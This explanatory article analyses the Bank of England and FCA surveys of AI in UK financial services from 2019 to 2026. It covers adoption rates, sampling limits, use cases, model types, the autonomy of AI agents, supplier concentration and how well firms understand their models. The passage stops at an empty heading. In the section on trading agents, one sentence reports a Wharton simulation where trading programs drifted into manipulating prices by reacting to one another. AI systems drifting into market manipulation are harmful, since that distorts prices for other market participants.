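# The Bank of England and FCA surveys of AI in UK financial services

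## How the surveys are done, and how many firms use AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed UK financial firms about machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI) four times, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Banks, insurers, investment firms, lenders and payment companies fill in a questionnaire on how they use the technology, who supplies it, how they control it, and what benefits and risks they see. The regulators publish the pooled answers without naming any firm. The 2024 survey has mattered most for policy so far, because the Bank drew on it in April 2025 when it assessed whether AI could threaten financial stability. The 2026 survey, published on 26 October, has the current figures.

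The Bank is the UK's central bank. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers, roughly to check that they could absorb losses and keep running. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. The FCA is a separate regulator that oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Both the PRA and the FCA regulate high-street banks, while consumer lenders and wealth managers are usually regulated by the FCA alone.

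The regulators' reasons for asking about AI have stayed much the same. In the first report, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), they expected the technology to make finance more efficient, but worried that it might amplify existing risks if firms' controls did not keep up. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) described the concerns more specifically: AI might weaken individual firms, lead them to treat customers unfairly, or make the financial system as a whole less stable. These concerns roughly match the responsibilities of the PRA, the FCA and the FPC, respectively. Breeden and Woods (2026), writing to the Chancellor for the Bank and the PRA, listed the survey among the ways they track adoption to prepare for risks that have yet to appear.

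### Who gets asked, and about what

In the first two rounds, the regulators chose which firms to survey. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) gives the fullest account of how they chose. The Bank picked 73 firms: 48 that both regulators supervise, 17 that were applying for permission to take deposits, and eight financial market infrastructures (the exchanges, payment systems and clearing houses that other firms use to trade and settle). It wanted to cover every type of firm it regulates, and it added several small firms that it thought were advanced in machine learning. The FCA wrote to another 95 firms in sectors from crowdfunding to motor finance, including firms that had answered the 2019 survey.

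By 2026 the survey was open to any firm. The Bank of England's *PRA Regulatory Digest* (2026) announced the voluntary survey on 5 June and invited replies until 31 July. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, Berchem (2026) wrote, "All firms are encouraged to complete the survey," and linked to the online form. The encouragement is the law firm's wording, not the regulators'. The Bank may also have approached selected firms, but its notice includes no information on this. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire.

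| Round | Firms approached | Replies | Sectors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Almost 300 | 106 | Banks, insurers, credit brokers, non-bank lenders, e-money firms, investment managers, trading firms, market infrastructure | Machine learning |
| October 2022 | 168 | 71 | Banking, insurance, non-bank lending, investment and capital markets, market infrastructure and payments | Machine learning |
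| November 2024 | No figure in the methodology | 118 | 50 UK banks, 19 insurers, 18 international banks, 31 firms from the other sectors | AI, with new questions on generative AI |
| October 2026 | Public invitation | 196 (105 in full) | Banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers | AI, including generative AI and AI agents |

In the 2022 survey, the regulators defined machine learning as a method by which a program fits a model to data and then predicts, recommends or decides, without anyone having written the rule by hand. They excluded simple linear regression unless the firm used a technique for selecting, shrinking or combining its variables.

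The 2024 definition is far looser. It describes AI as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines", including computer systems that learn, decide, solve problems or do other things that used to require a human mind. A set of hand-written rules for approving loans could arguably count as AI under this definition, and firms did list linear models among the kinds they used. The regulators had a good reason to widen the subject. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after they published the 2022 report, and by 2024 a survey without generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would have left out the kind of AI people were talking about most. In 2026 they widened the subject again to include AI agents, systems that can take actions towards a goal with some independence. Because the definition changed between 2022 and 2024, a firm could have gone from being a non-user to a user without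 changing anything it did.

### How many firms use AI

In 2019 two thirds of respondents already used machine learning "in some form". The headline for 2022 was 72%, and the regulators set it beside 67% for 2019, with a warning that the sample had changed. That looks like a modest rise. However, the 72% covers firms "using or developing" applications, and when the regulators came back to the figure in 2024 they split it into 58% using and 14% planning to. Anyone who lines up only the firms already using the technology therefore gets this:

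| Round | Already using | Planning or developing | Margin if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 67% | – | ±9 points |
| 2022 | 58% | 14% | ±11 points |
| 2024 | 75% | 10% | ±8 points |
| 2026 | 86% | – | ±5 points |

It is very unlikely that British financial firms gave up machine learning after 2019 and later returned to it, although the table shows use falling and then rising. In 2019, firms reported that 44% of their applications were still at a stage before deployment, against 10% in 2022. A firm with only a trial running could well have ticked "in some form" in 2019 but been counted as a developer in 2022. The samples are also small. The 58% figure for 2022 represents 41 of 71 firms, and a nine-point fall between two samples of this size is well within what chance would produce.

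The margins in the last column come from the usual formula for a 95% interval. For 2024 it gives 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 118), or 0.078, which is about 8 points either way. The 2026 margin depends on how many firms the 86% is based on. DIGIT attributes the figure to the wider survey rather than the full questionnaire, which suggests all 196 respondents and a margin of 5 points; with 105 it would be nearly 7. Questions that only the 105 answered, such as those on AI agents, have a margin of up to 10 points. By this arithmetic, the rise from 58% to 75% is more than chance. The rise from 75% to 86% only just is, because chance could easily produce a gap of 9 or 10 points but less easily one of 11.

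The sampling margin assumes that the firms were a random sample, which they were not. Firms decide for themselves whether to answer, and the 2022 report says that those already using machine learning may be more likely to do so. In that round 70% of the Bank's firms replied but only 21% of the FCA's, and no small fintech company or start-up did. Of the 168 firms approached, 41 said they used machine learning, 30 said they did not yet, and 97 did not reply. The true share among the 168 was therefore between 24%, if none of the firms that did not reply used it, and 82%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the range is several times wider than the sampling margin, and no formula based on the 71 replies can narrow it.

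Even this exercise is impossible for 2024 and 2026, because it requires the number of firms that could have answered but did not. Those surveys were open invitations, so they have no meaningful response rate.

The overall share of firms using AI also depends a good deal on which firms reply. In 2024, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks used AI (all but one of the 19 insurers and all but one of the 18 international banks in the sample), against 57% of market infrastructure firms, the lowest of any sector. Among the 81 firms outside insurance and international banking, the share was about two thirds. If insurers and international banks had made up half of the replies instead of just under a third, the overall 2024 figure would have been about 80%, even with no change in any firm's use of AI. The low figure for market infrastructure is also uncertain, because that sector, lenders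 and investment firms together gave only 31 replies.

It is hard to tell whether the change in recruitment raised or lowered the 2026 figure. A public call tends to attract firms that have something to report, which would raise it. But the call may also have reached smaller firms that the Bank would never have put on a list, and these tend to use less AI. The regulators wrote in 2019 that the findings were not statistically representative, and in 2022 that the findings should not be taken as describing the whole industry. According to DIGIT, they cautioned in 2026 that differences in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier rounds, and they presented the results as evidence about the participating firms. The FPC has wanted more replies from underrepresented sectors.

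Still, the share of firms using AI does seem to have risen since 2022. Firms' plans have matched what the next survey found, which is modest evidence of a real increase. In 2022, 72% of responding firms were using AI or planning to, and in 2024, 75% were using it. In 2024, 85% were using it or planning to, and in 2026, 86% were using it. The surveys covered different sets of firms, so the match is partly luck, but the pattern would be odd if the growth came only from changes in which firms answered. The size of each increase is much less certain.

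### What other surveys find

Surveys of a broader range of businesses find much lower rates of AI adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey of businesses from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. The regulators had found 75% a few months earlier. The plan attributes the gap to firm size, since adoption among larger firms across the economy was more than double that among smaller ones, and most of the regulators' respondents are not small. A typical British financial business is more like a two-person mortgage broker than an insurer with a data science team, so a survey that counts every business equally mostly reflects small firms. Size probably explains most of the gap, though the official category also includes real estate firms, which the Bank and the FCA do not survey.

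A more recent working paper, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several Bank of England economists, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms, in finance and outside it. It found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. UK finance, at 86%, looks moderately ahead of that. But the 69% is more than four times the 16% that the British government found across the UK economy about a year earlier, and a year's growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The wording of the question and the choice of respondents can evidently change the result by tens of percentage points.

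The same paper suggests that a firm's "yes" to using AI may mean little. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. An adoption rate counts a firm that pays for a few chatbot licences the same as one that uses AI to price every policy, so it provides little further information once most firms use AI.

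### Counting firms and counting use cases

The surveys use a different unit to gauge how much AI there is inside firms. In 2022 it was the "application", a whole system from data collection to deployment, which could contain several models. Respondents were to list two applications separately if they served different business purposes or differed much in their set-up. In 2024 the unit was the "use case", one application of AI within a firm, and coverage of the 2026 round uses the term "AI systems". All three leave some room for judgement. If five departments use the same writing assistant, one firm might count it once and another five times.

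AI use cases are spread very unevenly across firms. In 2024 the median respondent had nine use cases, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international banks. Of the firms that used AI, 56% had ten or fewer use cases and 10% had more than 50. By 2026, ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems in the survey, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

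This affects how to read the results, because many of the best-known figures are percentages of use cases, not of firms. A percentage of firms gives a small building society with one fraud detector the same weight as a global bank, while a percentage of use cases mostly describes the biggest users. If the ten biggest users in 2026 had each moved a tenth of their systems from in-house to bought-in, the share of bought-in systems across the survey would have risen by more than four percentage points, even with no change at the other 186 firms. The published rise between 2024 and 2026 was only six points. Nothing suggests this happened, but a change in a use-case percentage can come from a handful of large banks, or from one large bank answering in one round and skipping the next.

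Respondents in 2024 expected the median number of use cases to rise from nine to 21 within three years, and the share of AI-using firms with ten or fewer to fall from 56% to 31%. Whether they are on course depends on whether the "almost half" of firms with ten or fewer systems in 2026 includes the 14% that use no AI. If it does, the share among users is about 40%, which is roughly on course after two of the three years. If it covers only users, the typical firm has added AI much more slowly than planned.

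## What firms use AI for, and the benefits and risks they see

In 2019 firms mostly used machine learning to detect money laundering and fraud, and to deal with customers. In the case studies in the Bank of England's report of that year, banks used software for the identity checks they have to make before opening an account. It went through millions of documents and compared the details with blacklists. A second model might then rate the financial crime risk the customer posed, and once money started moving, a third flagged suspicious payments for a human analyst. Chatbots answered simple customer queries and passed the rest to staff. Insurers used models to estimate what a policy would cost them in claims, and sometimes what the customer would go on to buy, which could affect the renewal premium. Trading firms used machine learning to choose the venue, timing and size of an order.

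Crime detection ranked first partly because the regulators counted how many firms had at least one AI application in each area. Nearly every financial firm has to look for money laundering, while only insurers price insurance.

In the Bank of England's 2022 figures, customer engagement accounted for 28% of applications, risk management for 23%, and treasury (managing a firm's own cash and funding) for 0.4%. The survey covered between 1,300 and 1,900 applications, so treasury had fewer than ten. Percentages within areas this small mean very little. Treasury had the highest share of applications that were critical to their business area, at 40%, but that was only two or three applications.

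### The move towards office work

The Bank of England found that in 2024 the most common use of AI was optimising internal processes, reported by 41% of respondents, followed by cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). Since 75% of respondents used AI at all, a little over half of users had applied it to internal processes. Another 36% of respondents planned to use AI for customer support within three years, the largest expected increase, compared with 32% for regulatory compliance and reporting and 31% each for fraud detection and internal processes. If they all followed through, 72% would be using AI for internal processes and 64% for fraud detection.

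Operations and IT accounted for 22% of use cases in 2024, twice the share of retail banking (11%), with general insurance third (10%). In 2026, operations and IT had about 31%, according to DIGIT. The 2022 breakdown had no category for operations and IT, so the figures don't establish a shift from customer engagement in 2022 to back-office work in 2026. Much of the operations and IT work in 2022 was presumably counted under "miscellaneous", which also included human resources and legal departments and had 18% of applications. The rise since 2024 is more likely to be real, though a few big banks giving new tools to their programmers and office staff could account for most of it.

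The regulators also asked firms to rate the materiality of each use case, meaning how much it matters to the firm's business, finances and customers. In 2024 firms rated 62% of use cases low, 22% medium and 16% high. The low and medium ones were most common in operations and IT, the area with the most AI, and the high ones in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. These are the firms' own ratings and may not reflect indirect effects. For example, a firm might rate a coding assistant low even though someone could use it to rewrite part of a payment system.

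### The models behind the applications

In 2024, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of use cases, more than three times the share of any other type of model. The method builds a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. If a lender used it to predict defaults, the first tree might split applicants by income, and the next would mainly correct the predictions that were furthest off.

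Transformers, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and other large language models, came second with 10%. Most of the older uses of AI in finance involve tables of figures, such as account balances and claims histories, which may explain why the share was not higher two years after ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the detailed case studies in the 2022 survey relied on such structured data, and 57% of them used tree-based models, compared with 19% for neural networks. Tree-based models tend to do well on tables, while large neural networks have their greatest advantage on text and images.

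Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, made up 17% of use cases in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% for transformers, because nearly all large language models are transformers. One likely explanation is that the survey listed "third-party or proprietary models" as a separate model type, and firms that rent a language model from a supplier may well have recorded it there. Foundation models were most prominent in document-heavy departments, accounting for 29% of the AI models in legal departments and 28% of the use cases in human resources.

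Two years later generative AI accounted for 56% of reported AI systems. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 17% for foundation models, because "foundation model" describes how a model was built and "generative AI" describes what a system produces. For example, a bank that uses a language model only to sort complaints has a foundation model that arguably generates nothing. But the overlap is large, because most systems that write text or code run on foundation models, so the difference in definition is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap.

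Generative AI's share could have risen this much without firms retiring any of their older models, such as fraud detectors. Suppose, ignoring the difference in categories, that firms had 100 systems in 2024, of which 17 were generative. If they kept the other 83 and added only generative ones, the generative share would reach 56% at about 189 systems. That is roughly the growth firms had planned in 2024.

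### How far AI acts alone

The regulators wrote in 2019 that machine learning mostly seemed to support decisions people were already making. The most common safeguards were alerts for unexpected behaviour and a "human in the loop", meaning a person has to review or approve the model's decision before it takes effect. In 40% of the use cases, firms had also set the model to switch off automatically if it produced undesired outputs.

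By 2024, 55% of use cases had some degree of automated decision-making, which covers everything from close human oversight to none. Only 2% were fully autonomous. The number of use cases is a poor guide to the number of decisions, because a model that blocks suspicious card payments counts as one use case but may make more decisions in a day than all of a bank's staff.

The regulators also wrote that 24% "of those" were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions itself but leaves room for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, this is 24% of the 55%, or 13% of all use cases, and The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* used that reading. But the 2% for full autonomy is a share of all use cases, and if the 24% comes from the same breakdown, semi-autonomous systems were nearly twice as common. Both readings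 are consistent with the 55%, and the caption of the regulators' chart adds to the confusion by giving the unit as firms. Since it is unclear which reading the regulators meant, anyone quoting the figure should probably give both.

In 2026 the regulators asked about AI agents, and this time they reported percentages of firms. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. A firm could report more than one level of independence:

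| What the agents do | Firms that have deployed them |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The headline 80% figure probably overstates how established agents are, because a system that only advises people barely qualifies as an agent. The 46% figure is a better guide to how many firms let agents take actions. The 2% at the bottom represents two firms and isn't comparable with the 2% reported in 2024, which was a share of use cases.

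Firms most commonly used agents for office productivity and coding. Fewer used them for automated customer communications (16%, or 34% including firms that planned to within a year). At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the sensitive activities listed, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

Press coverage focused mostly on trading. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, described the use of AI for autonomous trading and execution as limited. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a *Financial Times* report, added that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. It also described a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs drifted into manipulating prices without communicating,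 by repeatedly reacting to each other. This gives firms reason to be cautious about how programs interact, as well as about a single program making a bad trade.

The 9% should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. Many respondents are building societies, insurers and lenders that do little trading of their own, so the share could be much higher among firms whose main business is trading. Firms are also holding back from giving agents control of trades, but they have used narrower models to help execute trades for years. Machine learning was already choosing the timing and size of orders in 2019.

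### What firms hope for and worry about

The regulators have asked firms to rate benefits and risks in every round, but the scales have changed. The benefits scale ran from 1 to 3 in 2019, and both scales ran from 1 to 5 in 2024, so the rankings are easier to compare across rounds than the scores.

| Round | Highest-rated benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fraud detection and anti-money laundering, efficiency, analytical insights | Lack of explainability, bias, poor results for customers, weak controls, inaccurate predictions |
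| 2022 | Data and analytics, efficiency, fraud and anti-money laundering | For firms: lack of explainability, biased or unrepresentative data, model complexity |
| 2024 | Data and analytical insights, anti-money laundering and fraud, cybersecurity | Data privacy, data quality, data security |

The top benefits have hardly changed, apart from the addition of cybersecurity, but the benefits firms expect in future have changed more. In 2019 they looked forward to personalised products and better services, which they thought could bring in revenue. In 2024 they expected benefits to grow most in operational efficiency, productivity and their cost base. This shift, broadly from raising revenue to cutting costs, fits with the many new systems in operations and IT. It is uncertain whether firms will achieve these savings, since most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had yet to see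 any effect on productivity.

Firms' main concern shifted from models to data between 2019 and 2024. In 2019, firms worried that they could not explain how a model worked or that it would fail in unfamiliar situations. In 2024, four of the top five risks concerned data: the three in the table, plus bias and representativeness. Generative AI may be part of the reason, since an employee can paste a customer's details into a chatbot far more easily than into a credit-scoring model, but the survey did not ask firms the reasons for their answers.

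Firms rated the risks of AI higher in 2024 than in 2022. In 2022 they rated them low to medium and expected them to stay at similar levels for three years, with most risks to consumers falling. In 2024 the average rating was slightly above medium, but different firms answered and the questions had changed, so the size of the increase is unclear. Firms in 2024 expected the risks to rise further, led by dependence on suppliers, model complexity and "hidden" models embedded in other products.

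Respondents in 2024 ranked cybersecurity as the greatest systemic risk, meaning a risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and disrupts services the economy needs. Dependence on critical suppliers came second, and respondents expected this risk to grow fastest. The use of common data sets or models came third. Cybersecurity was also near the top of the list of benefits. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had explained why it could be both a benefit and a risk in a speech a few weeks earlier, which The Stack quoted. She said AI could strengthen the defences of important parts of the system, but could also help attackers, for example with deepfakes that make phishing more convincing.

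Cyber risk was again the leading systemic concern in 2026, when 57% of respondents rated the exploitation of AI-related cyber threats at scale as a high or severe current risk, and 80% rated it high or severe for the next one to three years. The regulators published a ranking in 2024, so there is no comparable percentage for that year. Both 2026 percentages come from the same survey, so the 23-point gap between them is better evidence than most comparisons between rounds.

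### Whether benefits will outgrow risks

In the 2024 report, the regulators wrote that the average perceived benefit of AI would increase by 21% over three years and the average perceived risk by 9%. A reader could easily conclude that firms expect the benefits to outpace the risks.

The percentages describe changes in average scores on the 1 to 5 scale, and the two averages started from different places. Benefits began slightly below medium and risks slightly above it. Taking medium as 3, here is what the increases do to some plausible starting scores:

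| Benefits now | Risks now | Benefits in three years | Risks in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.27 | 3.38 |
| 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

In the middle row, benefits only draw about level with risks. Benefits finish ahead only if their starting score is more than about 90% of the risk score (1.09 divided by 1.21), and readers can't tell from the two percentages alone whether it is.

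The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 1. If firms had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4, every score would be one point lower, and the increases in the middle row would become 33% and 13%.

Subtracting the average risk rating from the average benefit rating would be a mistake, even with the exact averages, because a "medium" benefit from cheaper paperwork and a "medium" risk of leaking customer data are not amounts of the same thing. Some of the harm would also fall on customers, who did not answer the survey. The 21% and 9% figures do show that firms expected both benefits and risks to grow, and benefits by more points on the scale.

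### What holds firms back

In 2019 the main obstacles to using machine learning were inside the firms, and the largest was old IT systems. Many firms also said that machine learning was not a priority, that they lacked data, or that machine learning was hard to fit into existing processes. Firms rated none of these much above a medium constraint. Old systems were still the largest constraint in 2022, followed by the difficulty of integration.

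For 2024 the regulators ranked regulatory constraints separately from other constraints. Data protection and privacy was the largest regulatory constraint. 23% of firms called it a large constraint, 29% medium and 10% small. Rules on resilience and cybersecurity came next, along with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The most common complaint about data protection was the burden of complying, which 33% of firms mentioned. For intellectual property, lack of clarity was a more common complaint, mentioned by 18%. Only 5% mentioned a mismatch between UK and international rules on data protection.

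It is hard to say whether regulation has become more of an obstacle, because the 2019 and 2022 surveys asked different questions. In 2019, 75% of respondents did not consider PRA or FCA rules an unjustified barrier. In 2022, 47% said that such rules constrained them, though only 5% called the constraint large. A firm could easily have given both answers if it thought the constraint was justified. Neither question covered data protection law, which firms rated as the largest regulatory constraint in 2024. The PRA and FCA could do only a limited amount about that constraint because data protection law is outside their remit.

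Among the other constraints, the regulators ranked the safety, security and robustness of AI models first and a shortage of skills second. Their own figures suggest the opposite order:

| Constraint in 2024 | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Insufficient talent or access to skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

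Equal numbers of firms named skills and safety as constraints, but more called skills a large constraint, so any scoring that gives larger constraints more weight would put skills first. The regulators may have used a different calculation, but they do not explain it in the report. About four in five firms named each of these three constraints, compared with 62% for data protection. In 2019 the obstacles were mostly about getting machine learning to run, while by 2024 firms were more concerned with whether they could trust the models and find people who understood them.

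## Reliance on outside suppliers, and how well firms understand their AI

A firm that can't find people to build AI can buy it instead, and firms have been buying more. The regulators call an application a third-party implementation if an outside supplier did most of the work of developing or deploying it. These made up 17% of AI applications in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026.

The growth looks smaller over a longer period. The in-house share was 76% in 2019, which leaves 24% for suppliers, so their share fell to 17% before rising to 33%. The Bank of England noted in 2022 that the fall was unexpected, because its 2020 survey had suggested that banks were outsourcing more during the pandemic. Part of the later rise may come from the wider definition of AI in 2024, which included generative tools that few financial firms build for themselves. In 2024 the Bank expected suppliers' share to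 keep rising as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper, and it has risen since.

In 2024 suppliers had the largest share in human resources (65%), risk and compliance (64%), and operations and IT (56%). This is probably because these departments do much the same work at every firm. A supplier can sell the same identity-checking software to many banks, while an insurer's pricing model depends on its own claims history and is part of how it competes.

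Operations and IT contributes most to the overall third-party share. In 2024 it had 22% of all use cases but about 37% of the third-party ones (0.22 × 0.56 / 0.33). By 2026 it had grown to about 31% of systems. If the third-party share had stayed the same both within operations and IT and across all other areas combined, this growth would have raised the overall share from 33% to about 36%. So a little under half of the six-point rise could have come from firms using more AI in operations and IT, where they already bought most of it.

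The definition also misses much of firms' dependence on suppliers. A firm might write its own program, feed it data from a credit agency and run it on a rented cloud platform, and the application would still count as in-house. The Bank of England warned in 2022 that the line between in-house and outside applications was blurring. It found that suppliers had implemented only 13% of insurers' applications, but that 74% of insurers' applications ran on cloud platforms, up from 31% in 2019. For banks, the cloud figure was 8%. A bank that builds a customer service assistant around a rented language model might also report it as in-house, even though the assistant would stop working if the supplier withdrew the model.

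### How concentrated the suppliers are

In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to name its top three suppliers of cloud computing, of models and of data. They then calculated the share of mentions in each category that went to the three suppliers named most often.

| What firms buy | Suppliers named in 2022 | Top three's share, 2022 | Top three's share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 10 | Somewhat above 73% | 73% |
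| Models | 36 | 18% | 44% |
| Data | 34 | 25% | 33% |

The top three model suppliers' share of mentions rose from 18% in 2022 to 44%. The 2022 figure was only mild concentration, because any three of the 36 suppliers would have had 8% if respondents had spread their mentions evenly. The most likely cause of the rise is generative AI, because only a handful of companies make the leading language models and hardly any financial firm was using them in 2022. The cloud market was already concentrated by then, with 43% of firms using the biggest supplier.

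These percentages are easy to misread as market shares. Suppose a large bank and three small lenders each name three suppliers of models:

| Firm | Suppliers named | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Ash, Birch, Oak | £10,000 each on Ash and Birch, £20 million on Oak |
| Each of the three lenders | Ash, Birch, Cedar | £10,000 on each supplier |

Ash and Birch get four mentions each, Cedar three and Oak one, so the top three get 11 of the 12 mentions, or 92%, but receive only about 0.5% of the money. Suppose also that Ash, Birch and Cedar sell writing assistants that any of the firms could replace in a week, while Oak's model checks every card payment the bank handles and would take a year to replace. Oak has the fewest mentions, but its failure would do by far the most damage.

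The measure can also understate how widely a supplier is used. If every firm names three suppliers, one that they all use still gets only a third of the mentions. The top three model suppliers' combined share of 44% would then mean that, on average, 44% of firms named each of them. The measure can also miss shared suppliers. If two software companies rent the same language model from a third, firms that name only their direct suppliers would appear to have separate suppliers when they share one.

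Despite these problems, the rise from 18% to 44% is probably real, because the regulators appear to have used the same measure in both years and a change in respondents is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 2026 figure is harder to compare because, according to DIGIT, it is the three largest suppliers' 79% share of reported cloud and compute relationships. "Compute" means processing power, so the category is broader than cloud alone, and a relationship is not necessarily the same as a place on a firm's list of three suppliers. If a large bank could report ten relationships instead of three suppliers, the biggest users would count for more. The difference between 73% and 79% is therefore weak evidence that the cloud market has become more concentrated, though three companies clearly dominate it on either measure.

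A fault at one of these companies could affect many firms at once. 凤凰网 gives the example of a bad software update that causes several firms' trading systems to miscalculate risk at the same time. According to Wraight, 40% of respondents in 2026 rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. Respondents expected the same 23-point increase in concern about cyber threats, which started from a higher level. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published a month after the survey, also described AI developments as deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. The Treasury has designated four cloud companies as critical third parties, which brings them under the regulators' oversight.

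### How much the bought-in systems matter

Reliance on suppliers is more worrying if firms buy their most critical systems from them. Firms' own materiality ratings give some idea of whether they do.

Third-party and in-house use cases had very similar ratings in 2024. By 2026 they had diverged:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-materiality share of all systems | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of all systems | 33% | 39% |
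| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of third-party systems (calculated) | 17% | 10% |
| High-materiality share of in-house systems (calculated) | 16% | 5% |

The last two rows follow from the first three. Out of every 1,000 systems in 2026, 390 were third-party and 610 in-house. Firms rated 70 of the 1,000 high, and 53% of those, or 37, were third-party, leaving 33 in-house. That makes 37 out of 390, just under 10%, against 33 out of 610, just over 5%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 56 out of 330 and 104 out of 670. (The Bank of England itself gave 16% for third-party use cases in 2024, and rounding can explain the difference.)

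A third-party system was therefore nearly twice as likely as an in-house one to have a high rating in 2026. The 7% figure is heavily rounded, but this doesn't affect the ratio because the figure cancels out when one rate is divided by the other.

Suppliers provide 53% of high-materiality systems. Both bought-in and in-house systems were less likely to be rated high-materiality in 2026 than in 2024, but the rate fell much further for in-house systems. The 53% figure alone therefore doesn't show that firms have handed over a growing share of their important work.

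The number of high-materiality systems also rose, even though their share of all reported systems fell from 16% to 7%. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled (16 / 7 is about 2.3). If firms had reported 100 high-materiality systems in 2024 and 120 in 2026, for example, the number from third parties would have risen from 35 to about 64, while the number built in-house would have fallen from 65 to about 56. The in-house number would have risen only if the total number of high-materiality systems grew by more than 38%. Even that would not show that a typical firm had more of them, because 66% more firms responded in 2026.

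It is unclear why the high-materiality share fell so far. Firms may have added many generative tools for minor office tasks. In 2024 they rated 12% of their foundation models as high-materiality and 71% as low, so these models were somewhat less important to them than other AI. But if firms had rated the 56% of systems that were generative in 2026 like the foundation models of 2024, and kept their old ratings for the rest, the high-materiality share would have fallen only to about 14%. Either the newer tools are much less important than the earlier ones, firms have changed how they rate their systems, the 2026 respondents are different enough to matter, or some combination of these is true.

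Firms also have no common threshold for "high". A small lender and a global bank could buy the same product and reasonably rate it differently, and the total could shift if one or two of the biggest users changed their internal rating policies. Each rating reflects only how important a system is to one firm. If a hundred firms all rated the same assistant low, its failure could still be a serious problem for the financial system.

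### What firms know about their systems

In 2024 the regulators asked firms that were using AI, or planning to, how well they understood the AI in their operations. Of these firms, 46% reported a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the gaps largely to third-party models. About one in eight of the firms were not yet using AI, so some answers may have been about systems that firms were still choosing.

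The same survey found that 81% of firms using AI applied some method to explain their models, and more than half applied at least three. The most common were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%), both of which estimate how much each input to a model contributes to its predictions.

Suppose a lender's model estimates a 10% chance of default for the average applicant and 30% for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment. The estimate would be 14% based on her income alone and 20% based on the missed payment alone. Her income therefore adds 4 percentage points if it is counted first (from 10% to 14%), but 10 points if it is counted after the missed payment (from 20% to 30%). The Shapley value of her income is the average of the two, 7 points. The missed payment gets 13 points by the same method, and together they account for the full 20-point difference. Two inputs have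 only four combinations, but 20 inputs have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values.

Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by how much they matter overall. One way to measure it is to shuffle the values of one input, such as income, among all the applicants and see how much worse the model's predictions become. If they become much worse, income is important to the model in general, although it may have mattered little for a particular applicant.

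A lender could do all this and still understand its model only partially. Both methods show which inputs influence a prediction, but the lender might not know that a supplier had trained the model on data from years when few people defaulted. The methods are also easier to apply to a table with 20 columns than to a language model that reads a long letter of complaint. The number of firms claiming complete understanding is arguably more surprising than the number admitting to partial understanding, since even the companies that make large language models can't fully explain how the models arrive at their answers. The firms that claimed complete understanding may have meant that they understood what their systems were for and how they had set them up.

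In 2026 the regulators asked separately about in-house and third-party systems. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they developed themselves, but only 24% had deep knowledge of third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the supplier. These last two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few firms presumably had both deep knowledge and a supplier's assurances.

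Contracts can give a firm the right to information or compensation, but they don't enable its staff to notice when a model is going wrong. This problem predates generative AI. When the Bank of England asked firms for detailed case studies in 2022, some were unsure what kind of model they were using because a supplier had developed it.

Suppliers now provide most of the systems that firms consider highly important, and three quarters of firms don't report deep knowledge of what they buy. But the 53% is a share of systems and the 24% is a share of firms, so they can't be combined to work out what share of their most important systems firms lack deep knowledge of. A firm may investigate its one critical supplier thoroughly while knowing little about the rest.

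### Policies and monitoring

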